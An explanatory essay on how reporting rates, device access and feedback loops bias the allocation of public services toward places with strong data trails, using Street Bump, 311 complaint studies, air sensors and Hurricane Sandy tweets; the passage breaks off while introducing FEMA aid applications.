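# Allocating help when the people most in need leave the faintest data trails

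## How can a system that follows the data rank the neediest last?

Governments, aid agencies and health services rarely have enough money or staff to help everyone who would benefit, so they have to choose who gets help, which specialists call *targeting*. A city picks the streets its road crews will mend this month, and a relief agency with cash for ten thousand families picks the families. Each would like to choose by *need*, which here means how much a person or place would benefit from help, whether or not anyone has recorded it. An agency makes an *exclusion error* when it fails to help someone who should qualify, and an *inclusion error* when it helps someone who should not. Under a fixed budget the two errors occur together, because each wrongly included household takes the place of another.

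Surveyors and inspectors can measure need directly in a sample, but not across a whole country. Such measurements, made independently of what people happen to report, are called *ground truth*. They are slow and expensive to collect, so agencies have long relied on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. A *proxy means test* is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from surveyed facts such as its roof, assets and size. *Community-based targeting* instead lets neighbours decide together which households are poorest.

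Increasingly, the proxy is a *signal*, a recorded trace from which somebody infers need, such as a call, a post, a sensor reading, a phone record or an insurance claim. Signals are cheap to collect and arrive fast. New York City's 311 system, which residents use to report problems such as fallen trees, receives over 3 million reports a year, according to *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022). A *data trail* is all the signals that a person or place leaves in the systems an allocator can see. Some trails are much fainter than others for reasons unrelated to need.

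ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, are offline. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet and more than 95% of those aged ten and over own a mobile phone. In low-income countries, the figures are 32% and 57%. Internet use is also lower among rural residents (63%) than urban ones (82%), and five percentage points lower among women than men.

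In the United States, smartphone ownership and home internet access still vary across the population. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) reports that 98% of adults own a cellphone and 91% own a smartphone, but smartphone ownership drops to 80% in households with incomes under $30,000 and to 79% among people aged 65 and over. In the same survey, 57% of that lowest income group had home broadband, compared with 92% in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. County Data Briefs' *Households Without Internet Access* (2026), a tabulation of Census Bureau survey data, counts 8.6 million American households, 7% of the total, with no internet at home in 2024. These gaps limit *coverage*, the share of a population that appears in a data source at all. A scheme that took applications only through a smartphone app could cover at most four in five of the poorest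 American adults.

Phone owners also differ in how much data they produce. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) studied location traces from smartphones in the ten largest US cities during April 2019. In New York, a fifth of the users produced about 60% of the data points, and high poverty in a census tract was associated with up to 13% fewer points than in the city's median tract. Across the ten cities, that figure ranged from 4.9% in San Jose to 14.5% in Phoenix. These effects are modest compared with the gaps in phone ownership, but they add to those gaps.

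### Need times reporting rate

A simple model captures most of what goes wrong:

expected signals = need × reporting rate

The *reporting rate* is how likely a real problem is to produce a signal, or how quickly it does so. Suppose a storm hits two districts, each damaged home would benefit equally from a repair crew, and the city has 140 crews to send.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
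| Damaged homes | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reporting rate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected reports | 200 | 320 |
| Crews, split by reports | 54 (38%) | 86 (62%) |
| Crews, split by need | 100 (71%) | 40 (29%) |

If the city follows the reports, District A comes second, even though it has two and a half times as much damage as District B. Each crew in District A then faces about 19 damaged homes, compared with fewer than five for each crew in District B.

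A district's reports equal its need, N, times its reporting rate, r. District A therefore ranks below District B when N_A × r_A is less than N_B × r_B, that is, when the ratio of reporting rates (r_B / r_A) is greater than the ratio of needs (N_A / N_B). Here the ratios are 4 and 2.5. If District B's rate were 0.5, the two would tie at 200 reports each. Below that rate, District A would rank first, but it would still get too small a share of the crews as long as District B's reporting rate was higher than its own. At a rate of 0.4, for example, District B would send 160 reports, and District A would get 56% of the crews instead of 71%.

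Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this error. If the city pools reports from ten such storms, District A sends 2,000 and District B 3,200, so the split is still 38 to 62. If households report independently of one another, the standard error of District A's share falls from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.5, but the 33-point gap between its share of reports and its share of need stays the same, so the city becomes more confident in a wrong number. Only a change in the ratio of reporting rates can help. A door-to-door campaign that raised District A's rate to 0.4 would rank it first again, with 400 reports to 320, whereas a new app used mainly in District B would make the error worse.

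Measurements of both factors for the same places are rare because they require a survey. In Bogotá, the chamber of commerce asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime and, if so, whether they had told the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used the answers to build a simulation in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18% in half a year, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. In Kennedy, the victimisation rate was 13% and the reporting rate was 28%. That is 2.3 reporting victims per hundred residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Kennedy looks more dangerous in police reports even though a smaller share of its residents were victims.

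Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes at these rates, trained a standard crime-forecasting model on the reported ones, and used it to pick 50 squares of the city each day as "hot spots" for patrols. Usaquén received 20% of the hot spots that its true crime warranted, and Kennedy 126%. A model trained on every crime, reported or not, gave each district about the right number, so the error came from the reporting. The crimes were synthetic, and the model had the same form as the process that generated them, so the experiment isolates the effect of reporting but does not measure any police force's conduct. Dividing each district's predictions by its known reporting rate brought the district totals close to the truth but often picked the wrong squares, because a district-wide rate doesn't show where within the district the unreported crimes took place.

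How soon people report a problem matters, as well as whether they report it at all. Liu and colleagues treat reports about a given problem as arriving at random at a steady rate λ, so the average wait before the first report is 1/λ. They found that New Yorkers in downtown Manhattan report comparable problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. A dangerous branch in Queens therefore waits three times as long, on average, to be reported as a comparable one in downtown Manhattan, and if the parks department answers reports in order of arrival, it joins the queue that much later.

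### Why a real problem leaves no record

A low reporting rate can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason is that many people lack a device or a connection, and the ownership figures above show how common this is. A lack of network coverage explains little of it, since ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network, yet 24% are offline.

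Cost and distrust stop people who could otherwise report. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of national income per head, five times the worldwide figure of 1.2%, and an agency cannot tell a family that has run out of credit from one with nothing to report. The best evidence on distrust comes from research on crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites a finding that residents report more when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. Akpinar and colleagues also point to fear of repercussions and to documented cases of officers discouraging complaints to keep serious crime figures down.

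In the same literature, poverty and race are unreliable guides to reporting rates. In the studies that Akpinar and colleagues review, simple assaults were less likely to be reported in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but robberies and aggravated assaults were not. In one of those studies, assaults were reported most often when both victim and offender were Black (44%, against 25–33% for other racial pairings). People in greater need often leave fainter data trails, but an agency has to check whether this is true in its own case.

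A disaster can prevent its victims from reporting damage, so the reporting rate can fall as need rises. The wind that breaks roofs, for example, also brings down power lines and phone masts. Suppose a district has 1,000 homes, and assume for illustration that the share of damaged homes that send a report is 0.8 times the share of all homes still undamaged. With 100 damaged homes, the district sends 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 reports. With 500, it sends 200. With 900, it sends 900 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 72, the same number as with 100. An agency that takes 72 reports as a sign of light damage would mistake a district with 900 damaged homes for one with 100.

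People missing from official registers may well have asked for help. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) notes that a crime enters the records only if somebody reports it and the police then record it. It cites research on Kensington in which middle-class complaints tended to pass both steps, the police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. The overall recording rate is the share of victims who report multiplied by the share of those reports that the police record. If half of all victims report and the police record 40% of those reports, the overall rate is 20%, and an outreach campaign that only encourages reporting doesn't change the 40%. An applicant without an identity number or a registered address can similarly ask for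 help but never be recorded. Even a census, the broadest register most states have, misses some of the population, and the share it misses is called the *undercount*.

If every problem had the same chance of going unrecorded, the records would undercount problems but keep their proportions, and an analyst could scale them up. When the chance of a gap depends on need, or on something correlated with need such as poverty, the proportions are distorted too. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and the recorded data alone cannot show what is missing. For example, an analyst would expect 200 reports from 1,000 damaged homes at a reporting rate of 0.2, but also from 250 damaged homes at a rate of 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for city complaints, showing that an analyst who discards repeat reports about the same incident cannot separate how often problems occur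 from how readily people report them.

The meaning of "no record" therefore depends on the reporting rate. If a street has five damaged homes whose occupants decide independently whether to report, the chance that the city receives no reports at District B's rate of 0.8 is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. An inspector could fairly conclude from an empty log there that the street is not that badly hit. At District A's rate of 0.2, the chance is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three, so an empty log is almost no evidence of safety. A program that stores both empty logs as zeros loses this difference.

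### Candidate list, input, training target

What a faint trail does to its owner also depends on where the signal enters the system.

Data trails may determine the *candidate list*, the people or places that a system can consider for help. An agency might list every active phone number, or every street with at least one complaint. Boston's Street Bump, an app that logged potholes through drivers' smartphones, could list only streets where its users drove. A person with no trail is missing from the list, so the model can't rank them, however good or fair it is. People with faint trails can also be removed when the data is cleaned. Den Nijs and colleagues note that analysts of location data commonly drop users with few data points, and their results on poorer tracts suggest that this step removes the poor more often than others.

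A signal can also serve as an *input*, a recorded quantity from which a model makes its prediction. A faint trail can then help a person get aid. For example, an agency might survey a few thousand phone owners about what their households consume, and train a model to predict consumption from their phone records. If poorer owners make fewer calls and buy credit in smaller amounts, the model will learn to associate low activity with poverty and move less active users up the list for aid. Schemes that choose cash recipients from phone records depend on patterns of this kind. They exclude people who own no phone, because the model has no record from which to make a prediction.

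The arrangement needs ground truth from the place where it will be used. Den Nijs and colleagues found that a high share of graduates in a tract was associated with up to 7% fewer data points in New York but up to 24.6% more in San Antonio. When they trained a model on nine cities and tested it on the tenth, it did considerably worse on the unseen city in half the cases. A rule that treats sparse data as a sign of poverty could therefore fail when an agency applies it somewhere new.

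Even a small amount of ground truth can help. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines New York's abundant but skewed 311 reports with the city's sparse inspection ratings, which do not depend on complaints. The combined model predicted actual conditions better than models trained on either reports or ratings alone, with the largest gains where ratings were few.

The signal does the most damage when it is the *training target*, the quantity that developers train a model to predict or tell a system to maximise. If that quantity is the number of reports, a faint trail counts directly against the person who leaves it, and a stronger optimiser only maximises the wrong quantity more effectively. A model that predicted next month's reports perfectly would give 200 for District A and 320 for District B, and it would pass the usual accuracy checks because the test data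 come from the same reports. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) makes this point about crime records, from which a model may learn the habits of residents and police along with the pattern of crime.

Fairness rules can have the same fault. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a system that learns by trial and reward which of New York's municipal complaints to escalate. Its objective includes an equity term that divides each area's escalations by its number of complaints. According to the paper, this term reflects differences in reporting rates unless someone corrects for them beforehand. In the storm example, a city that escalated half the reports from each district would satisfy such a rule, but would reach 100 of the 1,000 damaged homes in District A (10%) and 160 of the 400 in District B (40%).

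### When help decides where the next data come from

Help changes the reporting rate, which we have so far treated as fixed. A new clinic produces medical records and a relief post produces registrations. If next year's budget follows those records, the money goes back to places that already have a clinic or a post.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear mathematical account of this loop. It concerns policing, where extra attention is often unwelcome, but the same mathematics applies to allocating help. The paper models one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area, and the mix represents the police department's current belief about where crime happens. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime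 there, which happens with probability λ_A or λ_B, the department adds another ball of that colour to the urn. It adds no ball for the area the officer did not visit.

If the two areas have identical crime rates, the mix of balls in the urn settles at a random proportion, and the odds of each proportion depend only on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, every final split from all A to all B is equally likely, so the department could patrol for ever without discovering that the areas have the same crime rate.

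If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is no longer random. The chance of adding an A ball on a given day is A's share of the urn, which reflects past visits, times its crime rate λ_A, so a lead compounds. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, area B should get 52% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets all of them. They also ran the urn with estimates of drug use for two areas of Oakland, California, that should have split the patrols 57 to 43, and again every patrol went to one area.

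Reports from residents weaken the loop, since they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but they do not remove it. In an example with crime rates of 10% in area A and 30% in area B, residents report at those same rates, and their reports get the same weight as patrol records. If x is A's share of the urn, residents' reports add an average of 0.05 of an A ball and 0.15 of a B ball each day, while patrols add another 0.05x and 0.15(1 − x). The mix stops changing when x equals A's share of the new balls, (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.35 − 0.10x), which happens at about 18%, even though A has 25% of the crime. In general, the error becomes small only if the two areas are very similar, nearly all the crime is in one of them, or the department gives little weight to what its own patrols find.

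Which places gain from such a loop is an empirical question. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. Traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes, developed bias just as the predictive systems did. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster, and in some runs it drew patrols towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies of other cities had suggested. The loop favours places that are already well represented in the records, rather than rich or poor places as such. In the allocation of aid, the well-represented places will often be the well-connected ones.

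One defence is to follow a signal that depends less on the agency's own presence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, used forecasts of homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault to choose patrol areas, because people are more likely to report these crimes than lesser offences, whether or not police are nearby. This weakens the feedback loop, but reporting rates still differ between crimes. In the national survey that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

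Ensign and colleagues propose a more general correction, discarding records in proportion to how often the agency goes looking. If patrols visit area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, the department discards 90% of the records patrols generate in A and 10% of those from B. Residents' reports don't need this filter. The chance that a patrol record enters the data is then 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9 for B. The visiting frequencies cancel, so the two chances differ only by the crime rates. Survey statisticians have done the equivalent since the 1950s with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection. In simulation, the correction brought the urn to the right shares. It did the same, with more noise, for the commercial forecasting program PredPol, although the team changed only the data going into it.

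The proof assumes that records from both patrols and residents rise and fall with true crime, and Ensign and colleagues say their remedy might fail without this assumption. The department can correct for how often it visits each area because it chose those frequencies, but nobody chose or recorded the rates at which residents report. If inspectors in the storm example learned of damage only from households willing to report it, even a perfectly corrected loop would settle at 38% for District A, the figure the correction was meant to move it away from. An area that the agency never visits and from which nobody calls has no records to reweight.

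## What did Street Bump, complaint lines and volunteer sensors show?

Boston's Street Bump app is a familiar warning about streets that produce no data. Drivers started the app before a trip and put the phone in a cup holder or mount. The phone's accelerometer, a sensor that detects changes in movement, registered each jolt, its GPS recorded the location, and the city mapped the results. The city sent a crew to inspect a spot once many users had recorded bumps there, according to *Mapping Speed Bumps from Your Mobile* (2014) from the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre.

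A rule like this magnifies differences in app use. Suppose the city sends a crew after three hits on the same pothole in a month, and app users pass at random. If users hit a pothole four times a month on average, it has a 76% chance of reaching three hits. If they hit it once a month on average, the chance is 8%, so four times the app traffic makes an inspection more than nine times as likely.

### How a warning became a reported fact

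In February 2013 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, described this risk to an audience of data specialists in California. Smartphones were more common in the wealthier parts of Boston and less common among older people, so areas with poorer or older residents would produce less data. CRN's *MIT Professor* quotes her as saying "we might see a future" in which wealthy, young areas got more attention than areas with older residents. InvestSMART's *Who can we trust in the big-data future?* reprints an essay from later that year in which she called such gaps "signal problems" and credited Boston's officials with concerted efforts to address them.

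On 1 April 2014 John Podesta, who was leading a White House review of big data, said the same risk had already become real. He said the app "wound up systematically directing city services to wealthier neighbourhoods", and the city then adjusted it. TechCentral.ie's *Big Data not without class* (2014) quoted the speech at length. Nextgov's *Big data policy preview reveals equity concerns* (2014) and Rampton (2014), writing for Reuters, repeated the claim without figures.

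A month later Podesta's own review, the White House's *Big Data* (2014), gave a different version. According to the review, the developers realised before the launch that the app could steer repairs towards wealthier neighbourhoods, so they first gave it to the city's road inspectors, who cover all parts of Boston equally, and the public added supporting data later. The only source for this is the app's former project manager, who had an obvious interest in the favourable version. The review is also inconsistent, since a page later it still lists Street Bump as an example of "inadvertent discrimination".

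Earlier press coverage supports the project manager, though. *App shows jarring role of cast-metal covers in Boston* (Moskowitz 2012, Boston Globe) reported that 25 city employees had tested the app, switching it on whenever they drove. Planetizen's *A Smooth Process for Detecting Potholes* also describes city inspectors testing it before a public release.

None of these accounts gives the number of repairs in each neighbourhood, so no measurement supports either the misallocation that Podesta described or the White House's claim that the developers prevented one. There is fairly good evidence, however, that the developers foresaw the problem.

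Having inspectors carry the sensors cost little because they were already driving around the city. It also meant that a street's place on the candidate list no longer depended on whether its residents owned smartphones. This benefit would weaken as the public joined in. For example, if inspectors pass every street twice a month, and app users add ten passes on a wealthy street and one on a poor street, the totals are 12 and 3. The city could correct for this by dividing each street's bumps by its passes, provided the app also logged trips without bumps.

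The test drives also showed that sunken or raised castings, the metal covers and grates over utility lines, caused more bumps than potholes did, although residents complained mostly about potholes. All the accounts agree on this ranking, but their figures differ. Moskowitz reported about eight castings for every pothole, while the Volpe Center attributes 35% of bumps to castings and 8% to potholes. The White House gives a total of 36,992 recorded bumps, but Moskowitz wrote of the "first 100,000" more than a year earlier, and neither explains how they counted. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump*, the city and the utility companies later fixed 1,250 of the worst manhole covers.

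### Complaints compared with inspected streets

The evidence on 311 complaint lines, which New York and many other North American cities run, is much better. Alper and Eisenson (2025) report in *Digital Service Delivery for Stronger Communities* that lower-income communities and communities of colour in Boston use 311 less than whiter, wealthier ones. Low use alone doesn't show that residents report a smaller share of problems, because their streets may have fewer problems, so researchers also need data on the actual condition of the streets.

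Kontokosta and Hong (2020), in *Bias in smart city governance*, had one for Kansas City, Missouri. City staff had visually inspected 29,884 stretches of street and scored each from 0 (needs rebuilding) to 100 (newly paved). Kontokosta and Hong combined these scores with 47,952 complaints about street conditions from 2014 to 2017, 21,046 responses to a survey of residents' satisfaction, and 66,308 violations of property rules. They divided the city into squares 500 metres across and calculated how many street complaints each square should have sent:

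expected complaints = (100 − average street score) / 100 × citywide complaint rate × miles of street × number of parcels

A parcel is a plot of land, which here stands in for a household. Each square's estimated reporting rate is its actual complaints divided by its expected complaints. Kontokosta and Hong classed the 407 squares with a rate below 1 as under-reporting and the 583 with a rate above 1 as over-reporting. The labels are relative to the formula's prediction, so most potholes in an "over-reporting" square may still go unreported.

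In the under-reporting squares, 55% of residents were Black, the median income was $35,626 and the average street score was 48 (one table gives 43). In the over-reporting squares, 80% of residents were White, the median income was $76,768 and the average score was 68. The city's engineers equate a gap of 20 points with about two years of wear.

Part of this contrast comes from the formula. A low street score raises the expected number of complaints, so a neighbourhood with bad streets is more likely to be classed as under-reporting even if it complains as often as its neighbours. The formula also multiplies street length by the number of parcels, so a square with twice the streets and twice the homes must send four times the complaints to keep the same ratio. That probably makes older, closely built districts more likely to be put in the under-reporting group. The survey is stronger evidence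 because the formula doesn't use it. Residents of the under-reporting squares rated street maintenance 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.91 in the over-reporting ones, so they knew their streets were worse and still complained less than the formula predicted.

Street complaints made up a larger share of all complaints in richer areas, while complaints about property conditions, such as dangerous or neglected buildings, made up a larger share in poorer ones. Kontokosta and Hong infer that people with serious hazards nearby save their calls for those. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a larger share of calls about derelict buildings leaves a smaller share for everything else. But it suggests that a city can't estimate one reporting rate per neighbourhood and apply it to every kind of problem.

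To see how this would affect repairs, Kontokosta and Hong calculated how one year's pothole repairs would be distributed under three methods: in proportion to complaints, according to street inspection scores, and in proportion to complaints adjusted for each square's estimated reporting rate.

| Median income of neighbourhood group | Repairs by complaints | Repairs by street scores | Repairs by adjusted complaints |
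|---|---|---|---|
| $25,738 | 413 | 543 | 626 |
| $42,977 | 453 | 425 | 395 |
| $59,492 | 397 | 378 | 323 |
| $97,885 | 401 | 319 | 320 |

If street scores are the ground truth, allocating repairs by complaints gives the poorest group 24% too few and the richest 26% too many. About 130 of the 1,665 repairs, or 8%, go to the wrong income group. Using the adjusted complaints reduces that to about 84, or 5%, but gives the poorest group 15% more repairs than the street scores would. Kontokosta and Hong call the adjusted version more equitable, which is a judgement about who should get priority, not a finding that it matches street conditions more closely than inspection does.

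The adjustment also depends heavily on inspection. It multiplies a square's pothole complaints by its expected street complaints and divides by its actual street complaints. If potholes made up the same share of street complaints everywhere, residents' reports would cancel out and the result would depend only on the formula for expected complaints. A square that sent no pothole complaints would get no repairs, whatever its weight. Kontokosta and Hong object to relying on inspections alone because they are slow, costly and go out of date. The practical case for their method is therefore that a city could inspect occasionally and use complaints in between.

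Kansas City's actual repairs don't follow the complaints-only column. The city fixed 0.022 potholes per mile of street in the poorest group, 0.034 and 0.041 in the next two, and 0.016 in the richest. The median wait from complaint to repair was four days in both under-reporting and over-reporting squares. The city evidently wasn't just sending crews where complaints were most common, although the poorest group, with some of the worst streets, still got about half as many repairs per mile as the third group.

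### When requests are only part of the cause

*Where the Sidewalk Ends* (De Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) matched Boston's 2012 and 2015 inspections of 24,527 stretches of sidewalk with the 311 repair requests residents made in between. On a 100-point scale, sidewalks improved by an average of 1.6 points in neighbourhoods with an above-median share of White residents and deteriorated by 0.9 in the rest. Higher-income neighbourhoods also did better, but the income gap became statistically insignificant once the analysis accounted for race and the sidewalks' condition in 2012, while the racial gap remained.

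Residents of whiter and wealthier areas made more requests. This resembles the storm example from the first section, but it is only part of the explanation. In de Benedictis-Kessner's fitted model, a street with no requests gained about 2.4 points if its neighbourhood was 75% White and lost about 1.9 if it was 25% White. Sidewalks in less White neighbourhoods improved as much as those elsewhere only when residents had made at least three requests. City workers also log extra problems they notice while out on a job, and they logged slightly more in whiter neighbourhoods (19 on average, compared with 16).

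These are correlations, and the model explains less than 1% of the variation between streets, so they describe a small average difference. Still, if they are roughly right, a campaign to raise 311 use in minority neighbourhoods would help those neighbourhoods but not close the gap. Correcting the complaint data would not close it either, because some of whiter neighbourhoods' advantage came through channels that don't involve complaints.

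Repairs may also be poorly matched to need for more ordinary reasons than biased complaint data. Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler found that a road's roughness modestly predicted whether New York City would resurface it, but did not predict resurfacing in three other cities. Not every badly maintained street in a poor district is therefore evidence of that bias.

Boston eventually changed how it chooses which sidewalks to repair. The consultancy Stantec describes its work on the change in *What do data and broken sidewalks have to do with equity?*. The city needed half a billion dollars' worth of sidewalk repairs and had $11 million a year to spend. When Stantec and city engineers inspected 1,600 miles of sidewalk, they found little correlation between complaints made through the 311 app and the places that needed repair. Residents of the highest-income areas complained most, and their sidewalks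 were often good. Under the programme that followed, the City of Boston's *StreetCaster*, officials choose where to rebuild by combining data on where people walk with measures of social vulnerability. Stantec has an interest in reporting a success, but its finding about complaints matches the independent research.

### A vehicle that drives every street

A city can also look for road defects by sending a vehicle down every street. Khahlil Louisy's *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*, written for Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions programme, compares residents' reports with a vehicle survey in Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighbourhood. Cyvl, a company that sells road surveys, supplied the vehicle data. Its vehicle carried cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its software identified 4,856 pavement defects. Residents had made 187,408 reports of all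 kinds over 14 years. Of 1,000 sampled reports, only 79 were within 50 metres of a defect the vehicle had found.

That figure reflects less badly on residents or the vehicle than it seems to, because the city may have filled a pothole long before the vehicle passed and because the two sources record different things. Cracks, which residents seldom report, made up 64% of the vehicle's detections, while residents complained about potholes, missing signs and illegal parking. Louisy adds that 99% of the vehicle's detections had no matching report. If that number comes from the same sample of 1,000 reports, as the arithmetic suggests, it is very weak evidence, since more than 186,000 other reports were left out of the comparison. The comparison also covers only one neighbourhood, so it can't show whether complaints miss more in poor areas than in rich ones.

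After Boston launched a redesigned 311 app in August 2015, reports rose by 82% across the city and by 235% in Jamaica Plain, where residents are younger and better educated than average. Parking complaints went from under 1% of the neighbourhood's reports to 17%, and its share of all the city's reports rose by about 83%. Its streets can hardly have deteriorated that much faster than the rest of the city's, so most of the increase presumably reflects easier reporting. A city that divided its budget by number of reports would still have nearly doubled Jamaica Plain's share.

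### Who hosts the air sensors

Volunteers also produce much of the local data on air pollution in the United States. They buy small sensors, most famously PurpleAir's, and publish the readings online. The sensors estimate the concentration of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can damage the heart and lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency adds these readings to its Fire and Smoke Map, which people consult during wildfires.

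Chung and Rohr (2026), in *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, counted 17,474 outdoor sensors with public data between 2016 and 2025. More than 12,000 were in the West, including 7,138 in California, while Mississippi had 10. Chung and Rohr did not analyse the hosts' incomes, but they cite earlier studies which found that sensors cluster in districts with higher incomes and more education, even though disadvantaged communities bear more pollution. Most sensors stay up once installed, and 59% had been on the network for more than three years. However, very few had the near-continuous three-year record needed for a proper comparison with official monitors.

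A missing sensor leaves a blank on the map, rather than the zero that a missing complaint leaves in a log, and mapmakers usually fill the blank using the nearest readings. Suppose sensors in a suburb read 8 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, and the true level beside a motorway two miles away is 14. With no sensor by the motorway, the map may show a level close to 8 there. If the unmonitored area were the cleaner one, the map would overstate its pollution instead.

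The first case is probably more common in cities. *Leveraging Citizen Science and Low-Cost Sensors to Characterize Air Pollution Exposure* notes that people with low incomes and people of colour are more likely to live near motorways and industrial sites. *Citizen Science in Air Pollution Monitoring*, a 2026 review, describes a project that put sensors at 22 households in eight disadvantaged communities in Southern California for six months. Communities with more poverty and more Black and Hispanic residents had significantly higher pollutant concentrations than wealthier areas nearby, and the readings showed hotspots near motorways and clusters of warehouses.

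Rural areas are harder to judge. Chung and Rohr report that rural sensors in Texas averaged 12.7 micrograms, against 7.9 for urban ones, which would mean places with few sensors have dirtier air. But 12.7 is also their average for Texan sensors less than a year old, and the two averages also match in Pennsylvania and Minnesota. Either the rural readings come largely from a few new sensors or the tables contain an error. Chung and Rohr also warn that people may have installed the newer sensors in response to pollution, in which case the readings would be higher than the usual level.

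A simple average of sensor readings gives too much weight to districts with many sensors. If two districts have equal populations, but one has 90 sensors reading 8 and the other has 10 reading 14, the average across sensors is 8.6, while the average resident breathes air at 11. An analyst can fix this by averaging within each district first and then weighting by population. Sensor readings are easier to correct than complaint counts because having fewer sensors doesn't lower the readings, whereas complaint counts fall when fewer people report. The correction needs at least one working sensor in each district, and a sensor beside a motorway may be a poor guide to the air on a street half a mile away.

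## Whom does disaster relief miss when it follows calls, posts and applications?

After a hurricane, a relief agency has only days to work out who needs help. It often starts with what survivors send, such as social media posts, helpline calls and applications for aid. Much of the evidence on posts comes from Hurricane Sandy, which reached New Jersey on 29 October 2012, killed 72 people and did about $50 billion of damage. People wrote about the storm heavily on Twitter (now X), and some tweets included a location, so researchers could compare where people tweeted with where the damage occurred.

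### Were the worst-hit places quiet?

Across the United States as a whole, they were not. Shelton, Poorthuis and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy*, found that about 30% of the country's located tweets about Sandy came from the New York metropolitan area. That alone says little about the storm, because a great many Twitter users live there. Two members of the team dealt with this problem a year later. Poorthuis and Zook (2015), in *Small Stories in Big Data*, divided the country into hexagons and calculated a ratio for each one:

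odds ratio = (hexagon's share of all Sandy tweets) / (hexagon's share of a random sample of all tweets)

A ratio of 2 means that a hexagon sent twice as many Sandy tweets as expected from its general Twitter activity. A map of the raw counts looked much like a map of population, but the map of ratios largely followed the areas that Sandy hit hardest. Other researchers have also found more Sandy tweets where models predicted more damage.

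The corrected map hides places that were badly hit but sent few tweets, because Poorthuis and Zook plotted the lower end of each ratio's 95% confidence interval. They did this so that a handful of tweets from an empty part of Wyoming would not look like a disaster. Suppose two hexagons both have a ratio of 2, one from 200 Sandy tweets and 100 random ones, the other from 2 and 1. If the national totals are very large, the lower bound is about 1.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A small town that had lost its phone masts could therefore get one of the lowest values on the map. The ratio also compares Twitter users only with other Twitter users, so it cannot correct for residents who never tweet.

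Within New York City, however, a community's socioeconomic make-up predicted its number of Sandy tweets better than its population or level of damage did. Communities with more young, male and educated residents tweeted more. Xiao, Huang and Wu (2015) report these findings in *Understanding social media data for disaster management*, where they modelled the number of tweets using four kinds of factor: mass, material, access and motivation.

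Anderson, Kogan and colleagues (2016) note that some of the most affected areas were underrepresented in the Twitter conversation. They studied tweets by 41 residents of Far Rockaway, a vulnerable New York neighbourhood that Hurricane Sandy badly damaged. Some wrote that the media, the city government and the relief effort had abandoned them. These residents could still post, so their tweets cannot show how many of their neighbours were silent.

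The national and local results are compatible. The gap in damage between the New Jersey shore and Wyoming is too large for differences in Twitter use to reverse their ranking, but those differences can reverse the ranking of two neighbourhoods in the same city, as in the earlier example of two storm-hit districts. Tweets can show an agency which region a storm has hit, but the agency usually knows that already from the weather service. They are a much poorer guide to which neighbourhoods need help first.

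*Are vulnerable communities digitally left behind in social responses to natural disasters?* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2019), a later study, found fewer tweets per resident about Sandy in socially vulnerable counties, but it covered only the week before landfall. It counted 16,913 tweets with location data across 628 counties in the eastern United States. It then compared tweets per resident with rainfall, population density, distance from the coast and an index of social vulnerability, which combines 14 census measures such as poverty, old age and lack of a car. Tweets per resident were also higher in counties nearer the coast.

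The tweets were sent before the storm, so they show who was discussing its approach, not who reported damage. Many were about preparations, and Wang and colleagues suggest that poorer people may have tweeted less partly because they were less able to prepare. Counties are also far too large for deciding which streets or neighbourhoods to help. The team used them because many smaller areas would have had no tweets about Sandy, and even the counties averaged only 27.

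### Calls that never become applications

After a disaster in the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps households pay for temporary housing, repairs and other needs that insurance does not cover, but only if they apply. *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this aid worked in four recent disasters. About 70% of applicants use FEMA's website. The rest use its mobile app, telephone helpline or temporary recovery centres, or apply with help from FEMA staff in the field.

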